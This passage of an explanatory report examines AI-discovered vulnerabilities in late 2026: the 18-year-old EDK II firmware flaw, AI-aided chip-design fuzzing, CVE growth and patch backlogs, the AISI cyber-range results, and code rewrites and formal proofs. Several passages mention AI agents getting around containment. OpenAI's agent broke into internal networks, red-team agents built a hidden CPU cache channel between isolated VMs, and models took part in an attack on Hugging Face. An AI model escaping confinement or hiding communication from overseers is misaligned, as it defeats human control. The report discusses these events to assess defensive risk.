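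The attacker's program would run before the operating system and its defences. It could also get past Secure Boot, a check that the operating system carries a trusted digital signature. In a lab test, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was on. The attacker's program would run only once, but it could install another that runs at every start. After that, the owner could not trust any sandbox on the machine.

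### Who is exposed

An attacker could reach fewer machines than headlines about "most servers on planet Earth" suggest, because that phrase describes how widely manufacturers use the code. A server is exposed only while it boots over the network, which takes between seconds and a few minutes, and only to an attacker on its local network, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*. That attacker can reliably crash the server, but can run a program on it only if they know which build of the firmware it has.

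Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux for businesses, says the flaw does not expose machines that boot from a local disk or are already running, so almost all home computers are safe from it. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) points out that many servers try network booting first every time they are switched on. A server that normally ends up loading from its disk may therefore still run the vulnerable code briefly, and a company may have more exposed servers than it thinks. Owners who don't need network booting can turn it off.

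Intel said it knew of no affected product among those it still supports, and Arm called the flaw "not directly applicable" to its products, according to *The Bug That Boots* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI. AMD referred customers to the makers of their machines. These replies make sense for a firmware flaw, since a server can start up with faulty code even when its Intel, Arm or AMD processor works correctly.

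ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) found no reports of real attacks as of December 2. It lists reports of public exploit code but warns that such code is often fake.

The flaw would be more useful to an AI agent after an escape than during one. An agent confined to a computer with no network connection could not reach a booting server, but one that had already broken into a company's internal networks, as OpenAI's agent did in July, would be better placed to try.

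### Why people missed it for 18 years

The faulty code had been in EDK II since April 2008. The first reports called the flaw 16 years old, counting from November 2010, when developers carried the mistake into the code for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Google and Anthropic later traced it to the 2008 code.

Anthropic says that maintainers revised that code four times, security auditors reviewed it, and fuzzing projects tested it, all without catching the mistake. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes, can find a flaw only if a test runs the faulty code under the right conditions. Those conditions are harder to recreate for firmware, which is designed to start a real machine. The mistake also causes harm only in an unusual case, which Anthropic believes human reviewers tend to overlook.

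The security company Quarkslab had come close to finding the 2008 mistake. Its January 2024 report, *PixieFail*, disclosed nine flaws in the same networking package. The report concerned the IPv6 code, which brought many more network protocols into the boot process and so gave attackers more to target. That code contained the 2008 mistake too. But Quarkslab had not attempted a full audit, and SecurityWeek reported that it found the nine flaws during a "cursory inspection". Finding that many in a quick look suggests that the package was in poor condition and that finding a tenth did not necessarily take superhuman skill.

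The package had also been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. It is a better example than PHP of Altman's point that people hadn't used the new models to look at everything.

### What the two models did

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May with a review system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates, and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. This spares engineers some of the work of ruling out bogus reports, which PHP's security team has to do by hand. Google's engineers then built the lab attack on Secure Boot.

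Anthropic discovered a server firmware flaw in early September. Its *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) credits the work to the company's Frontier Red Team and an internal research model. The model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools to suggest where the mistake was. It also wrote a fix, tests for it, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked these before sending the fix to the maintainers, and TianoCore refined it.

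There is no reasonable doubt that the flaw is real, because TianoCore published an advisory and changed its code. Outsiders have to rely on two companies that sell AI for accounts of how much of the work the models did. TianoCore credits Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google. Matrosov was already a well-known firmware specialist, and where an expert points a model can matter a great deal, as it did with PHP. Still, the two rival companies found the same flaw using different models and methods, which makes it hard to dismiss either account as marketing. This is the best-documented case of AI finding a critical flaw below the operating system.

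Google's date of May puts the two discoveries at least three months apart, though some reports put them at about the same time. Faisal reports Anthropic's warning that if two laboratories found the bug within weeks of each other, others with similar tools could have found it too. The longer gap makes that warning more serious, because the flaw remained unrepaired in public code throughout.

### From discovery to repair

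The finders had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027 so server makers could prepare. They coordinated the work through Akrites, a new effort by the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to handle flaws found by AI. But in September AMI posted a public pull request (a proposed code change) that described the flaw and included a fix. After the finders noticed the pull request, TianoCore published its advisory on October 22, at least ten weeks earlier than planned.

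| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake enters EDK II | April 2008 | |
| Google finds it | May 2026 | 18 years and 1 month |
| Anthropic finds it | Early September | 3 to 4 months |
| TianoCore merges the fix | October 15 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| TianoCore publishes its advisory | October 22 | 7 days |
| HPE builds fixed server firmware | November 11 to 13 | 20 to 22 days |

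The fix entered the code 137 to 167 days after Google's discovery, depending on which day in May Google found the flaw, but only five or six weeks after Anthropic's. A patch written by a model may have helped speed up the fix, though the dates alone can't establish that. AMI had also proposed a fix in September.

Attackers had longer than the seven days between the fix and the advisory. AMI posted its pull request publicly in September, at least 22 days before the advisory, and anyone who read it in that time could have learned about the flaw before most server owners did.

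TianoCore merged a patch for the flaw into EDK II's source code on October 15, a week before the advisory. On October 28, Hermes wrote that the advisory still described the flaw as not patched, while Fadilpašić (2026), in *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, reported that patch code was already available. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) notes that the advisory listed the affected version as the code as it stood on September 14, which was before the merge.

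For owners of physical servers, though, "not patched" was the more useful description, because their servers probably had no patch when the flaw became public, even though EDK II's source code did. Owners install firmware that the server's maker has built from that code, tested and released. The earliest fixed firmware with a known date is HPE's, from mid-November. The fix also missed EDK II's August release and first appeared in the November one.

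Virtual machines got fixes sooner, because their virtual firmware is a software package on the host computer. Amazon fixed the package in one of its versions of Linux on October 30, eight days after the advisory. The updated package does not fix the physical server's own firmware. In early December, Debian's stable releases still lacked a fix, and Ubuntu had not finished assessing the problem.

HPE's updates cover several generations of its servers. Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model and offered them for many older boards only on request. Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes take six to twelve months or more to reach machines in use. Counting from October 15, many servers would get the fixes between April and October 2027, and some would get them later.

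According to ThreatRoundup, EDK II's maintainers now argue that keeping such discoveries secret achieves little when somebody else's AI can easily repeat them. The two separate discoveries support that view. But this flaw became public through a supplier's mistake, and there is no evidence that attackers had found it first. Server makers had to produce updates after publication, and a delay until January would have given them time to prepare those updates beforehand.

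### Other firmware discoveries

AI had helped find flaws of this kind before EDK II. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that its researchers, with help from its AI assistant Security Copilot, had found 20 flaws in the open-source bootloaders GRUB2, U-Boot and Barebox. Bootloaders prepare a machine and load its operating system. Eleven of the flaws were in GRUB2, which starts many Linux computers. The researchers also used ordinary methods such as fuzzing and manual review, so the case doesn't show that a model can find such flaws alone.

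Anthropic has since published another flaw in U-Boot, which many routers and other small devices use. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89 · uboot* credits the discovery to Claude and the assessment to the company's security team. The credit to the model is clearer than in Microsoft's case, although it again comes from the model's maker.

All of these projects publish their source code, so a model can search them like any other program. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and there is no particular reason a search that broad would stop at the operating system. Much commercial firmware is closed, but suppliers build a good deal of it on open code such as EDK II, so a flaw in the open code can reveal one in a closed product.

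### Close to the processor

Outsiders have a harder time finding flaws in microcode because chipmakers keep it secret. A chipmaker could give its own microcode to a model, and Intel has taken a step toward doing so.

Network World's *Intel says Google engineers spotted Xeon vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a five-month joint review of TDX, the Intel technology that isolates virtual machines. Intel's attack researchers and Google's cloud security team found five vulnerabilities and 35 less serious weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. They used manual review, custom tools and AI-assisted code analysis.

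Intel confirmed the results, so the flaws are well established. AI's contribution is much less clear, because the total doesn't separate the model's findings from those of the people and other tools. The AI might have found the worst flaw or only some of the minor ones.

The review also does not show that AI can find microcode flaws. TDX relies on features built into the processor, but much of it runs as a program that Intel writes, signs and loads onto the chip. Analysing that program is closer to reviewing firmware than to examining microcode or circuits. The distinction matters less to cloud customers, who use TDX to protect their data from whoever runs the server, because a flaw in the program can weaken that protection too.

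Other cases may be hard to recognise because chipmakers' advisories usually name the people who reported a flaw but rarely mention the tools they used. A researcher could have found a microcode flaw with a model's help without readers of the advisory knowing.

### Bugs in chip designs

Engineers write a processor's design as code and simulate it before manufacturing the chip. They run test programs on the simulated processor and compare its results with those of a reference program that follows the official instruction set. A mismatch means one of the two is wrong. The hard part is writing tests that exercise the rarely used parts of the design.

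In 2024 Mohamadreza Rostami and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Texas A&M University, described ChatFuzz, which uses a language model to write these tests. They trained the model on machine instructions instead of ordinary text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for tests that reached more of the design. In 52 minutes, ChatFuzz covered about 75% of the conditions they measured on RocketCore, an open-source processor. An earlier fuzzer needed about 30 hours to reach a similar level.

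A longer run produced 199,000 tests, and about 6,000 of them caused a mismatch. Most were repeats, and the researchers narrowed them down to just over ten distinct mismatches. These included two new bugs in RocketCore, while others came from mistakes in the reference program. In 2025, a team with some of the same researchers reported using a successor called GenHuzz to find ten new vulnerabilities in open-source processors.

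AI models far smaller than the ones Altman was talking about have therefore helped to find real mistakes in processor designs. But the researchers had the complete design and could see which parts each test reached, so the method suits outsiders less well than chipmakers, who can fix the mistakes they find before production.

ChatFuzz would also miss many of the flaws that worry processor researchers most. An ordinary simulation of a processor's logic leaves out the electrical effects behind Rowhammer. ChatFuzz also checks only for incorrect results, so it would miss Spectre, because a processor with that flaw still produces correct results.

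AI agents have used a weakness below the operating system, though not one they discovered. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that in an OpenAI test, agents in separate virtual machines communicated through a property of the processor they shared, after testers asked them to find a way. Security researchers had already demonstrated this weakness. The result still matters for containment, because a model can get around a barrier just as well with a known weakness as with an unknown one.

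### How much of the hardware claim holds

If "hardware-level" includes firmware, the bold version of Altman's claim is mostly true. AI models have found serious flaws in firmware, including one in EDK II that affects code running below the operating system on most of the world's servers. The claim that nobody expected such discoveries is wrong, because Quarkslab had found nine flaws in the same package more than two years earlier, and Microsoft had reported AI-assisted discoveries in bootloaders in 2025.

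The evidence supports only the cautious claim that AI could help a chipmaker find microcode flaws. The TDX review makes this plausible, but it doesn't identify a microcode flaw that AI found.

Language models have helped find bugs in open processor designs, but these results don't include an unknown flaw in a commercial chip. They also give no support to the idea that AI is using physics that people don't understand, and OpenAI's agents relied on a well-understood weakness.

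A discovery of that kind could still be unpublished because of coordinated disclosure. Google knew about the EDK II flaw for at least 144 days before TianoCore's advisory, and the finders had planned to wait until January.

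## Whether patching can keep up (October to December 2026)

Altman's claim that people can't "just patch all the bugs" is easier to check than his hardware warning, because governments, software makers and security firms count flaws and fixes. Taken literally, the claim has always been true, since large programs always contain mistakes. The practical question is whether defenders can fix the flaws attackers would use before attackers get to them. Altman doubts they can, because AI finds flaws quickly, organisations react slowly, and the next model will find more.

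### The rise in recorded flaws

The number of CVE entries published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German article, gives counts of 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracker CVE.ICU. The pace also rose during the year, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google researchers cited in Greig's *Google* (2026). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had recorded 57,883 entries in the first eight months, so roughly 40,000 more appeared in the next eleven weeks.

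VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI is behind "a majority of what we're seeing", but some of the increase comes from how CVE numbers are issued. The CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue them, and the Linux kernel's developers give one to almost any fix that might affect security. A CVE entry records that somebody reported a flaw and somebody else accepted the report, not how dangerous the flaw is. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of bugs fixed in an update is a misleading guide to risk for the same reason.

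Microsoft's monthly updates show the same surge. The company used to fix about 100 flaws a month, but in October it fixed 1,413, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). That is more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). About half of November's flaws could let an attacker who already had some access to a machine gain more control over it.

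Every flaw in Microsoft's total has a patch, so these numbers don't show that patching is failing, although people often cite them as evidence that it is. Microsoft, a rich company with AI tools, has shown that it can write and release more than ten times as many fixes as it did a year ago. Its customers have the harder job of testing and installing them. The share of machines that have each month's fixes after, for example, two weeks would better measure whether customers are keeping up.

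### Flaws waiting for repair

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on, and they can't expand as Microsoft can. The best public evidence about them is Anthropic's ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about one reported flaw in 23.

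VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck sells information that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits when people distrust raw counts, but its figures match Anthropic's records.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives Anthropic's later count of 629 findings confirmed as patched, so the ledger seems to lag behind the repairs. The ledger also covers only open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies with access to Anthropic's model, such as Microsoft and Cisco, fix flaws in their own products without adding them to the ledger. In May, Anthropic described a Palo Alto Networks release with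 over five times as many patches as usual.

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%, according to a statement quoted by Openwall (2026), a security project that runs mailing lists. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws and confirmed 629 patches, or 12%. Maintainers had therefore fixed a larger share, but the number of reports without a confirmed fix had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

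Some of those reports will never lead to a fix because they don't describe a vulnerability. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers and warns that some may be false positives. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. PHP's security team found that even bogus reports take up maintainers' time.

Findings also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. The ledger's best-known total, 37,966, is the number of candidates that a model produced. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November 2 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck doubts this 94% success rate because of the many duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that many reported findings duplicated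 others and that the company stopped counting them in November. Whatever the true rate, people had yet to check five out of every six candidates.

Attackers don't have to wait for this checking. Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if a program crashes a server, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may have to stop treating patients.

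Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The 30-day period is due to start in January 2027. A shorter period makes sense if another model is likely to find the same flaw soon, and it gives slow companies a reason to hurry. But Anthropic estimates that critical firmware fixes take six to twelve months or more to reach machines, a delay that owners of servers affected by the EDK II flaw now face. If Anthropic applied the 30-day limit strictly to firmware, most owners would learn of a flaw long before they could do anything about it.

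The ledger records only whether a maintainer has written a fix, the first stage of a repair. A proper test of Altman's premise would track confirmed flaws from the day each was reported, counting how many had a patch after 90 days and then how many affected machines had installed it. Nobody appears to have published such figures for the whole industry.

### The UK institute's hardest network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the best evidence for Altman's premise that models keep improving. It tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, called ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

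AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. It follows many recommended security practices. Earlier ranges had contained a weak route for the model to find, but the builders of Zero Energy deliberately left none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, published on December 1. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these details:

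| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The April and December ranges differ too much for their scores to be compared directly. The comparison within Zero Energy is more informative, because all three models faced the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped find the PHP flaws and took part in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time. Its two successors never failed in a completed run, and the newer one cost less than half as much. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier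 ranges.

Real attackers would face some obstacles that the models did not. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A setup error let the models reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break into other machines first. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that uses a hypervisor to isolate passwords, because it worked poorly in a network of virtual machines. But many real companies have old equipment and careless users, which this network lacked.

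The most important caveat for Altman's argument is that the network had only the patches available before September 2026. It lacked the roughly 2,400 fixes Microsoft released in September and October, though many of those may be for products it didn't use. The result shows that a current model can compromise a carefully designed network that is a few months behind on patches, but not that patching is useless. AISI could test that by installing the missing patches, correcting the setup error and running the same models again. If the models still succeeded every time, Altman would have a much stronger case.

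The NCSC did not wait for such a test before telling organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in AI has changed their risks.

### How many flaws attackers use

The strongest evidence against Altman is that attackers ignore most flaws. VulnCheck estimates that they exploit about 1.4%, a share that has stayed steady while the number of recorded flaws has doubled. In July the firm found that attackers had used only about 1% of flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). If defenders could tell which flaws attackers would exploit, they could fix those first and take their time over the rest.

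When the total number of published flaws grows, defenders have more exploited flaws to deal with even if attackers exploit the same share. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws published in each of 2025 and 2026, the number of exploited flaws doubled along with the total, from about 700 to about 1,400.

Other counts show a smaller rise. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have used. Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found that additions to the catalogue rose 37% in a year when published flaws rose 105% (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). CISA had added 217 flaws in 2026 by November 10. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

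Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, lists 674 for those eight months. It warns against dividing exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total rose when more organisations gained the right to issue CVE numbers, which has nothing to do with attackers. The catalogues also record when a flaw was listed, which may be years after it was published. Some flaws from 2026 will be added later, once attackers have learned to exploit them or investigators have discovered that they did. Counting how many flaws from each month attackers had exploited within a fixed time of publication, such as 90 days, would avoid most of these problems.

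British officials also reported in early November that they had not yet seen exploitation rise as fast as discovery. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November 24 the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. But those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Organisations that had installed existing patches and secured their passwords would have avoided many of the attacks, so the rise is a reason to patch faster rather than give up on patching.

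Defenders can also predict where some attacks will occur. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, says that 44% of this year's exploited flaws are in devices at the edge of a network or tools for managing computers remotely. The firewalls that hackers compromised after PHP2Shell are an example. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends prioritizing flaws by evidence of attacks, whether an attacker can reach the machine, and the harm to the business, because a severity score alone doesn't show any of these.

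This approach works only while defenders have time to react. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches than to look for unknown flaws. Microsoft's thousand fixes a month therefore also show attackers where to look for flaws on machines that have not been updated. If AI makes exploits easy to write, attackers may start using flaws that were previously not worth the effort, and the 1.4% figure would become a poor guide.

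### Whether the old bugs will run out

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If people introduce fewer bugs in new code than they fix in old code, patching could eventually get ahead. Microsoft's fixes fell from 1,413 in October to 1,093 in November, which fits that idea, but one month is too little to establish a trend.

Researchers could use a method that ecologists use to count fish to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one AI company finds 100 flaws in a program, another independently finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second company found 40% of the first company's flaws, so it presumably found about 40% of all the flaws. The total would then be about 200, of which the two companies have found 140 and missed about 60. A larger overlap would suggest that fewer flaws remain.

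Independent searchers found the same flaws in PHP and in EDK II, which is mildly encouraging. But similar models probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low. The searches would also have to be thorough, and the companies would have to compare complete lists.

The number of flaws that matter also depends on who is searching. In PHP, for example, a Mythos scan came before the August discovery, and more critical flaws followed in November. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, separates easy bugs from hard ones, which a program can't detect without information about what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what. Better search could find all the easy bugs in a well-maintained program fairly soon, but hard ones may persist as long as people keep changing what they want their software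 to do.

### Rewriting programs

Altman's alternative is to rebuild systems, and AI has already made one part of that, moving code to another language, much less work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, from Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so the project also serves as advertising for the model.

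GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that this took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or about 15 cents a line, not counting salaries, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

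These cases show that a company can afford to translate a large program, but not how much safer the program becomes. Programmers sometimes have to switch off some of Rust's checks for memory errors. Rust also does nothing about a program that gives the wrong customer access to a file, or about exposed passwords like those that AI models used over the summer. Researchers could measure the benefit by searching equally hard for serious flaws in the old and new versions and comparing what they find.

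PHP would also be harder to replace than Bun or the Copilot agent, because a single company controls each of those. Millions of sites depend on details of PHP's behaviour and on add-ons written for the current version, which is one reason the 2024 repair stalled. AI might write a new PHP in weeks, but website owners might need ten years to move to it.

### Proving that programs are correct

A test checks a program on some inputs, while a formal proof can establish mathematically that the program has a certain property for every input within the proof's stated limits. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

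Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. On October 22, Anthropic announced that in a project with Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), suggests that proof could become a normal part of software development rather than being reserved for aircraft and weapons.

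The number of libraries is a poor guide to how much each proof covers. One result, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could not rule out all such errors, even under those conditions. But the result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several parts at once. The seL4 proof covers far more of what its kernel is supposed to do, so dividing its 20 person-years by the effort spent on one of the new proofs would exaggerate the progress.

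Saxe gives two reasons why proofs can't remove every security bug. People never specify perfectly what they want, so a program may match its specification and still do something harmful. Modern software also spans several organisations that don't share their code, so nobody can examine the whole system. A proof about one library is still useful, because attackers can no longer exploit the mistakes it rules out.

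Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as specified. A typical proof treats memory as a set of cells that change only when a program writes to them. Rowhammer breaks that assumption, and most proofs leave out timing leaks like those behind Spectre. A program with a correct proof can therefore still leak secret data on a faulty chip.

### Chips already in service

Rebuilding software can indirectly help the owner of a flawed chip. Most Spectre attacks require the attacker to run a program on the machine first. If a company replaces a web server's software with a version that remote attackers can't break into, those attackers lose one way to do this. Developers can also build workarounds such as the retpoline into the new version, although these slow it somewhat. A manufacturer could rewrite a machine's firmware in a safer language and release it as an update, but it would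 have to test the update on every model.

This protection is weakest where people deliberately run code they don't trust, as cloud companies and AI developers do. They could put each customer or agent on a separate machine so that none share a processor, but that costs more.

If neither software nor microcode can contain a flaw, the owner has to wait for a new chip. Chipmakers can use AI to test and formally verify more of their next designs, which would make future sandboxes more reliable but would not help processors already in data centres. Altman's proposal is therefore a reasonable long-term plan for software, but it offers most owners only partial protection against a serious silicon flaw until they can afford a replacement.

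### When the remedy is replacement

Cryptography now faces a similar problem. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced that the companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use.

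Fixing a weakness of this kind requires switching to a different algorithm rather than correcting the code, because even a program that follows the current algorithm perfectly has the weakness. In 2024 the US published replacements designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect these algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

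Most computers can make this change through software updates, so their owners have a better option than owners of a flawed processor. Some devices can't, because the algorithm that checks the signature on new firmware is permanently built into the chip. If that algorithm is one of the weak ones, an attacker might eventually be able to forge an update, and the owner would need new hardware.
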